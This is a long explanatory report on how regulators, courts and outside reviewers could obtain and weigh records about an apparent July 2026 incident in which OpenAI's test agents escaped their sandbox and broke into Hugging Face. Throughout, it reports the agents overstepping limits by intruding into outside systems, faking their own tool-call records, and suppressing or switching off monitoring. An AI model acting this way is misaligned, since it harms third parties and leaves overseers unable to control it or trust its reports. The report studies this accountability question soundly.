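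A judge can also order a company to keep particular logs. In May 2025, in a copyright dispute in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete, including ones that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. It had to keep saving new conversations until late September. An order to keep the July agents' transcripts would raise much smaller privacy concerns because they began with test instructions rather than people's personal questions, though the agents did pick up some private data.

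### Alabama's 16 requests

Alabama was the first state known to have issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, rather than only sending a letter. It issued the subpoena on 20 August with a deadline of 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) gives the purpose as finding out whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

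Most of the requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* concern what happened. OpenAI has to name everyone involved in the test, describe its safety measures, list every account and system the agents used, and produce its documents on other break-ins by its models. Request 4 bears more directly on the company's state of mind, because it covers everything about OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion.

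Requests 8 and 9 are the most useful for telling negligence from recklessness. Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and Request 9 requires the related documents. If an engineer warned the person who approved the restart on 7 July, these requests should reveal the warning, its date and its recipient. Request 14 could also help, because it asks for material about concerns that OpenAI lacked safety policies or oversight.

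OpenAI could reasonably call Request 8 too broad, because it has no time limit and isn't confined to ExploitGym. At a company that tests models constantly, it might cover thousands of routine remarks. A request limited to concerns about the sandbox or the package service between May and July would cover most of what matters. But the broader request would produce a complete list, which would show how many similar warnings came to nothing.

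Naming the people who complained also puts them at risk. The 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing, and The Next Web suggests reading that demand together with request 8. The protection helps, but an engineer who learns that her concerns could end up in a state's files may still be more careful about writing them down. Alabama could make this less likely by letting OpenAI identify people by role first and asking for names only where a warning looks important.

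The subpoena's instructions require OpenAI to produce earlier drafts as well as final versions. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must list the date, author, recipients and general subject in a searchable form. This list can be informative even if the state never reads the documents. For example, an entry for a message from a security engineer to the legal department on 6 July, with the subject "package service", would show that someone thought the problem serious enough to tell a lawyer before the tests restarted.

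The Next Web points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama or its consumers, which may be OpenAI's best objection. A state consumer law is an odd way to investigate an internal test in California. Alabama could answer that it is investigating whether OpenAI misled Alabamians about how safely it works, and that the test is evidence of that. If OpenAI refused outright, the state would have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

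Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the state's chief counsel, said in a television interview that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026) reports in *Katherine Robertson* that Robertson wanted OpenAI to be honest about what had gone wrong before the state decided whether to take legal action. Her remark doesn't show that OpenAI refused to comply, because companies often answer broad subpoenas in instalments after negotiating over what investigators need.

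### What California received

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena about incidents resulting from the operation of OpenAI and its models. The state served the subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI 47 days later.

The state says it received mostly public material and redacted messages to outsiders. If so, it got almost nothing that could show what OpenAI's staff knew, because those messages show only what the company wanted outsiders to think. The state doesn't mention receiving any internal messages or incident tickets.

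Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged 80 or more losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. By that account, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, though many of the undisclosed ones may have been minor.

OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesman, Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so. In August, another spokesman had promised to share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" once its review was complete, and the report came out that month. This is a form of cooperation, but the company chose which of its records to include in the report, whereas a subpoena lets someone outside the company decide which records to demand.

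Some of the redactions may be justified, because OpenAI's messages to the organisations its agents entered could describe unfixed security holes or identify victims who want to stay anonymous. But these are weaker reasons to withhold details from the state than from the public, since California law forbids investigators to disclose private business information they obtain this way, except in reports to their own department or in court. OpenAI could also have asked for extra restrictions on the most dangerous details instead of blacking them out.

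Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Investigators should therefore ask for the monitoring system's own output and records of who received it, as well as staff messages. The messages can show whether anyone responded to an alert, but they would miss an alert that reached no one.

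Before it sued OpenAI, California could have asked a judge to enforce its subpoenas. Now it can also use ordinary discovery, which includes questioning OpenAI's employees under oath, and a judge will rule on each refusal. The lawsuit also helps OpenAI in one way, because the state has to explain how each request relates to its claims.

### The FTC and the European Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic together. California's inquiry overlapped with the FTC's from the start. The state announced its subpoena of OpenAI a day after reports that the federal investigation would probably escalate, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Each ran to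 more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises a story based on an unnamed source. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

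A company would find it hard to argue that the FTC needs proof of wrongdoing before demanding information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency can investigate on suspicion, "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must still be reasonably relevant and not too vague. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if it still refuses to answer, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

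The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's powers, which cover unfair and deceptive business practices. To show that a safety claim was deceptive, the agency can compare what a company told customers with what its incident records contained on the same date. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, but the comparison might still show that someone approved a reassuring statement after reading an alarming report.

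In Europe, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to Euronews, which first reported it on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

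*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers these incidents at all, because it exempts research and testing. The Commission seems willing to test the point. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. If documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, with access that can extend to source code. No American investigator of the break-in is known to have had anything similar.

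| Who is asking | Means used | Last known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Letter of 3 August asking OpenAI to keep records | OpenAI has notice of what to keep, but the letter can't compel it to produce anything |
| Alabama | Subpoena of 20 August | The state said on 16 September that it hadn't received everything |
| California | Subpoena of 30 September, lawsuit of 16 November | The dispute over records can now go before a San Francisco judge |
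| FTC | Civil demands of 14 October, then a demand for executives' testimony | As far as is publicly known, the FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law |
| European Commission | Information requests, made public in October | The Commission is assessing the replies and may open formal investigations |

Several authorities requesting the same records can be more effective than one because they can compare the answers. The FTC may share confidential material with state law enforcement officials who agree to keep it confidential. If OpenAI gave one authority a list of 80 incidents and another a list of 60, the authorities could compare the lists and ask OpenAI to explain the difference, though the public might never learn that either list existed.

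### Twenty million chats

Private plaintiffs usually have to sue before they can request logs. The largest known dispute over an AI company's logs is in the New York copyright litigation, where newspapers and authors accuse OpenAI of copying their work. The newspapers wanted to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing names and other details that could identify users.

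OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. On that estimate, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats would be relevant, and the rest would be strangers' private conversations. Wang thought the other chats could also matter, for example to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they show what people normally do with ChatGPT. She considered the privacy risk acceptable given the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order.

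District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to the company. He also held that Wang didn't have to pick the least intrusive way of getting the evidence.

The ruling helps anyone who wants the July agents' records, even though it doesn't bind a California state court. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, so a plaintiff could request them all and still seek far fewer documents than the newspapers received. The privacy objection is also weaker. OpenAI's better objection would be security, because the transcripts contain stolen credentials and working methods for breaking into computers.

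OpenAI's proposal to do the searching itself would be more dangerous in a case about state of mind. Suppose an engineer wrote on 8 July, "it's doing it again, leave it till Monday." That could be the most important message in the case, but a search for "Hugging Face", "sandbox" or "ExploitGym" wouldn't find it. A plaintiff would do better to ask for every message a few named people sent on specific days. Alabama's request for the names of everyone involved is a sensible first step.

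### Can a company's messages to its lawyers come out?

Logs are not privileged just because a company sends them to its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An engineer doesn't have to reveal what she told OpenAI's lawyers about 27 June, but a court can still make her say whether she read the alert.

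Reports written after an incident are harder to classify. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant, and the bank claimed that the report was protected because it was prepared for litigation. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it. Mandiant already had a contract for similar work, and the judge concluded that Capital One would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. OpenAI's internal reviews could face the same argument, because a company whose agents have escaped needs to know how they got out, whether or not anyone sues.

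In the copyright litigation, the authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted two collections of books that came from a pirate library. OpenAI at first said it deleted them because it wasn't using them, but later treated its reasons as privileged. In a more unusual ruling in November 2025, Wang found that OpenAI had given up its privilege and ordered it to turn over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, which she indicated could show wilful infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025). She objected to OpenAI's changing position and thought that a company can't defend itself by saying it acted in good faith and then hide the evidence of what it believed.

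American copyright law normally caps statutory damages at $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 books, the maximum would rise from $30 million to $150 million. The lawyers' messages could therefore help the authors far more than another log showing that the files were once on OpenAI's servers.

Wang's order shows how a company can put its privilege at risk, but it may not determine what the authors eventually read, because OpenAI said it would appeal. In such an appeal, a district judge can set aside a magistrate judge's order that is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Courts are also cautious about privilege because a lawyer's message can't be made confidential again once the other side has read it.

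The same argument would face more resistance in the Hugging Face cases. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court strongly protected lawyers' advice, holding that a judge generally can't demand to read it to decide whether it is privileged. But if OpenAI told a jury that it restarted the tests on 7 July because its lawyers had approved the new safeguards, the state would ask to see their advice. OpenAI could avoid this problem by relying on the engineers' test results instead.

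### From the lawyers' files to the courtroom

A protective order can set different levels of access. The parties' lawyers and experts might read staff messages at their own offices, but examine the agents' attack methods only on a computer with no internet connection. Such an order makes it much harder to argue that a log is too sensitive to produce, but it may also bar the plaintiff from telling anyone what the log contains. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge forbid a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through discovery in its own case.

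Before a jury can use a log, someone has to authenticate it by showing that it is what it appears to be. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. An engineer could testify that she recognises the file, or a witness could explain how the logging system works and why its results are accurate.

Rule 902 removes the need for a live witness in some cases. Under paragraph 13, a qualified person can certify in writing that an accurate electronic system produced the record. Paragraph 14 allows the same for copies, which the person certifying them usually checks by comparing hashes, long numbers that a program calculates from a file's contents. If even one character in the copy were different, the two hashes would almost certainly differ.

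A matching hash proves only that the copy is identical to the log as it stood when it was copied. If an agent altered a log on 5 July and OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the two hashes would still match. This is plausible because the July agents had administrator access to parts of OpenAI's network and faked some of their own tool-call records. Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A court could accept OpenAI's alert log as genuine and still doubt whether an absence of alerts on a given night means nothing happened.

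California's rules, rather than the Federal Rules, govern the two lawsuits in San Francisco, but they lead to a similar result. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a driver challenged photographs and data from an automatic red-light camera. The California Supreme Court upheld their use, relying on a presumption that printouts accurately represent what a computer has stored. It also rejected her claim that the data was hearsay, because hearsay is a statement by a person, not a machine. On that reasoning, a court could admit an agent's remark that its user had authorised only the target server as a machine's output. OpenAI could still argue that jurors would give the remark too much weight.

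AI summaries of logs may need closer examination than the logs themselves. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standards that apply to an expert's opinion. That requirement would be sensible for a summary of a thousand transcripts, given the mistakes Wijk and colleagues found in theirs.

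The public's chance of seeing a log improves once a party uses it in open court. Under rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court, a judge can seal a record only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access, publicity would probably harm that interest, and no less restrictive measure would protect it, and must then seal as little as possible. A judge might seal a working attack method, but probably not an embarrassing message from a manager. The rule doesn't apply to records that the parties file in disputes over discovery, however. If California and OpenAI settled before trial, the public might learn only the terms of the settlement, even if the state's lawyers knew exactly who had read what on 27 June.

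### Why California's AI safety law may not have required a report

Subpoenas would matter less if companies had to report serious incidents promptly. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the break-in may have fallen outside the law because nobody was killed or injured and the harm wasn't catastrophic, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

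The first reason is strong, because under SB 53 losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The known damage at Hugging Face is far from meeting either test.

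The exclusion for evaluations seems narrower than KQED suggests. It belongs to a separate category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not attempts to fool the scorer, so California could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would surely dispute.

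A report under SB 53 wouldn't have revealed much about anyone's state of mind. The law requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public wouldn't have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. It would mainly have been useful as an early official record of when OpenAI said it had discovered the problem, which investigators could later compare with the company's tickets.

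Another part of the law might be more useful to them, because a developer that redacts the safety documents it has to publish must keep the unredacted versions for five years. California could then check whether the redacted passages contained a rule that OpenAI broke in July.

### Europe's rules on logs and incidents

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring some companies to create logs. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

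These duties wouldn't have helped with the July break-in even if they had been in force, because an internal hacking test isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Six months is also short for a lawsuit. California sued just over four months after the attack ended, which was quick for such a complex case.

Article 55 places a different duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. For newer models, the duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so the 2027 deadline shouldn't apply to that model, although The Next Web wrote that the incident duties relevant to the break-in don't start until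 then.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Under the code, a company should first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the code covers the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's five days probably ran from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in, until 25 July. The exact start would depend on whether anyone at the company had made that link earlier, so establishing the deadline requires the same internal records as resolving the dispute over recklessness.

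### A right to evidence in European product claims

Courts in many EU countries give a plaintiff far less access to the other side's documents than American courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change that for people harmed by defective products, which now expressly include software and AI systems. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, but only to products that reach the market after that date, so it can't be used for anything that happened in July.

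Suppose the shopkeeper and the stranger live in France, she uses an agent released in 2027, and the folder it deletes contains his family photographs. He sues the developer. Under Article 9 of the directive, he must present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, which might include the agent's logs and file-deletion test results. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets, and can restrict who may read a document or attend a hearing. If the evidence is too technical to follow, the court can require the developer to present it in an understandable form.

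Under Article 10, if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise, but it will have withheld the records that an honest developer would normally want to show. The claimant must still prove that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 also lets the court presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

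Hugging Face couldn't use these rules even for a new incident, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the stranger could recover the cost of restoring his photographs but not his business accounts.

The presumption concerns a defect, not intent. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and its maker can be liable without having been careless. A court could therefore presume the agent defective without deciding whether the developer knew that it deleted strangers' files. If the developer instead handed over the documents, and the stranger found a pre-release test report showing that the agent had deleted other people's files, he would have evidence of both the defect and what the developer knew when it put the agent on sale.

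## How much can outside reviewers with private access settle?

A company can also let an outsider read its private records and publish only the conclusions. Suppose the shopkeeper doesn't want the stranger to see her messages, but shows them and her agent's log to a retired engineer. After a day of reading, he reports that she never realised anyone else used the server. The stranger hasn't seen the evidence, so he has to judge the report by how the engineer came to write it.

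He should ask who chose the engineer and who paid him. He should also ask whether the engineer searched her phone himself or read only the messages she had printed out, whether he questioned the friend she wrote to, and whether she could cut passages from his report before he published it. He should also ask what she asked the engineer to find out, which is easy to forget. If she asked only why the agent deleted the folder, the engineer's report could be thorough and honest and still contain nothing about whether she had foreseen the deletion.

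### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in does well on some of these points. OpenAI invited the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, but didn't pay them. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but used it to analyse the records.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, which may have influenced the researchers more than money did. They disclose that they were aware their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but because they disclosed the influence, readers can take it into account.

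OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set based on a simpler search, bringing the total to about 1,300. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, when the on-call staff let the run continue.

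OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The researchers' private report to the company had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. Such a statement is very useful because it lets readers know whether the redactions matter without revealing what was redacted.

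The main limit was the seven questions that the two sides agreed on. The researchers were to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. None of the questions concerned what OpenAI's staff knew, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the conversations were about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data.

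The review is therefore almost no help in deciding whether anyone was reckless on 27 June or 7 July, but it did fill one gap in OpenAI's account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that the company's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described the prompt's main requirements.

### CrowdStrike and the review OpenAI kept for itself

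OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike early in its response. In its 29 July update, OpenAI described CrowdStrike's job as checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effect on others. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike also helped to "validate key findings" and suggest improvements, and was among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers.

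As far as is publicly known, CrowdStrike has not published its own report on the incident, so readers can't tell which findings it checked, what it saw, or whether it disagreed with anything. Its involvement is mildly reassuring, since a security company has a reputation to protect and wouldn't want a client to misdescribe its work. But the public knows CrowdStrike's conclusions only from OpenAI's account. The arrangement with the lawyers may also help OpenAI argue that CrowdStrike's findings are privileged.

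Nothing in these descriptions suggests that CrowdStrike examined what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI largely reserved that subject for its own review. In its public summary in August, it wrote that it was continuing to review the "process and operating practices" behind its detection and response before the incident. Its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the wider review. Both outside reviews, as publicly described, were about the models, while the inquiry most relevant to recklessness was internal. A company may have decent reasons to investigate its own employees privately, including fairness to them.

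### What a law firm found at Cruise

An outside review can examine people as well as machines. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended the company's permits and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

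Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out whether Cruise's staff had deliberately misled the regulators. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails, texts and internal chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and vendors. The companies published the firm's report in January 2024.

According to Quinn Emanuel's report, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In several meetings, a poor internet connection seems to have prevented officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that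 leaders or employees intended to deceive regulators.

The authorities went further. In June 2024, Cruise agreed to pay California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500 for withholding information. In September, it agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million after submitting written crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the US Attorney for the Northern District of California. It agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charge.

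The law firm and the prosecutors don't directly contradict each other, because the firm didn't establish an intention to deceive but didn't rule one out either. Cruise's admission was also part of a settlement, so no jury tested it, and a company might accept a modest fine to end a criminal case. Still, ten months after its own lawyers had found intent unproven, Cruise accepted responsibility for an offence that requires intent. The review established who knew about the dragging much better than it explained why they didn't mention it.

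A reader could have predicted some of the firm's findings from who had hired it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law firm clears 95% of client companies whose staff did not mean to deceive anyone, and 60% of those whose staff did. If the probability of deception starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a report that clears the company multiplies the odds by 60/95, or about 0.63, and the probability falls to 39%. A report that finds deception multiplies the starting odds by 40/5, or 8, and the probability rises to 89%.

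On these assumptions, a reviewer's criticism of its client is far more informative than its reassurance. Quinn Emanuel's harsh description of Cruise's leadership therefore deserved more weight than the firm's conclusion about intent. METR's generally warm remarks about OpenAI's cooperation should be discounted for the same reason, though less heavily.

### Reviewers who stay

Wijk and colleagues arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, and Quinn Emanuel also began after the event. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies announced that they would let outsiders work inside them before an incident occurred.

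In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Among other duties, these evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their published conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

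Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is a sensible reason to give outside evaluators private access, since they can read that material and share their evidence and reasoning with the public. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

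Reviewers with private access can compare a company's public and private accounts, as METR did with an earlier Anthropic report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out. A similar comparison could help in a dispute over state of mind if a company had published a confident statement about its sandbox while its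 private version contained doubts.

Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the building it works in also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

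The objection about authority seems right. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. The ties matter too, but METR's correction of the speed-up figure suggests it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, at least over something fairly minor. Nobody yet knows how METR would behave if its staff found that a senior manager had ignored a warning.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman pledged "employee level" access in September, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.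 A short delay gives the company time to fix a security hole, but a long one could keep a damaging finding from the public until after a product launch.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. That may be true, because companies seem to have promised less in the accord than Altman did.

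Apollo Research and OpenAI already disagree about the scope of one assessment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers from a group called Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

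Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the scope, but they know about the dispute because Apollo insisted on being free to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that freedom, readers might have taken a cautious report next spring to mean that Apollo had found no problems.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | The company's control over publication | Did it cover what staff knew? |
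|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, plus talks with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No |
| CrowdStrike at OpenAI | Not public | Its conclusions are known only through OpenAI | Not as far as OpenAI has described |
| Quinn Emanuel at Cruise | Over 200,000 documents, with 88 people interviewed | The companies that hired the firm published its report | Yes, including whether they meant to mislead |
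| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Narrow redactions but no veto | Possibly, if it checks whether staff keep safety commitments |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay | Not in Apollo's or Transluce's announced plans |

The announced plans for OpenAI's assessors mostly concern models and tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks of examining how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. That work could reveal that the tests are poor, but it probably wouldn't reveal who had known this.

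Even so, a resident reviewer could be an unusually good witness to someone's state of mind. If one had sat with OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June and written down why they thought the run could continue, her notes would date from before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight couldn't have influenced them. But the staff might have spoken less freely in front of her, especially if they realised that a court could later demand her notes.

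### Why air-accident investigators don't assign blame

The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. Air-accident investigations are similar, except that the investigators have legal powers.

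Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can issue subpoenas and lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts but not lawyers. It then publishes a probable cause.

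Federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The rule is meant to make pilots and engineers more candid, since the board's conclusions can't be used against their employers in such a lawsuit. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, so the rule mainly keeps the board's opinion about the cause away from the jury.

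Under a long-standing rule, the NTSB cannot publish the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The public can therefore read the crew's words alongside the board's reasoning. OpenAI's limit of 30 quotations looks a little similar, but the company under review set that limit.

Investigators can examine what people did without assigning blame. The NTSB investigated the crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. It found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed to the crash. The board left it to others to decide whether anyone had been negligent or reckless.

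If the US Attorney General decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must give up its priority in the investigation to the FBI. Investigators with different aims therefore take the lead when the harm may have been deliberate. An agency for investigating AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB, would be well placed to find out why the responders' finding on 27 June never reached OpenAI's leaders, if that is what happened, but poorly suited to deciding whether someone had lied about it.

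### When is a review worth relying on?

Outside reviews are fast. Wijk and colleagues published their findings 44 days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents, while prosecutors took more than 13 months to reach their agreement with Cruise. Reviewers can also read working attack methods and stolen credentials that nobody should publish, and they often understand the material better than a judge would. A review is clearly an improvement when the alternative is the company's own account.

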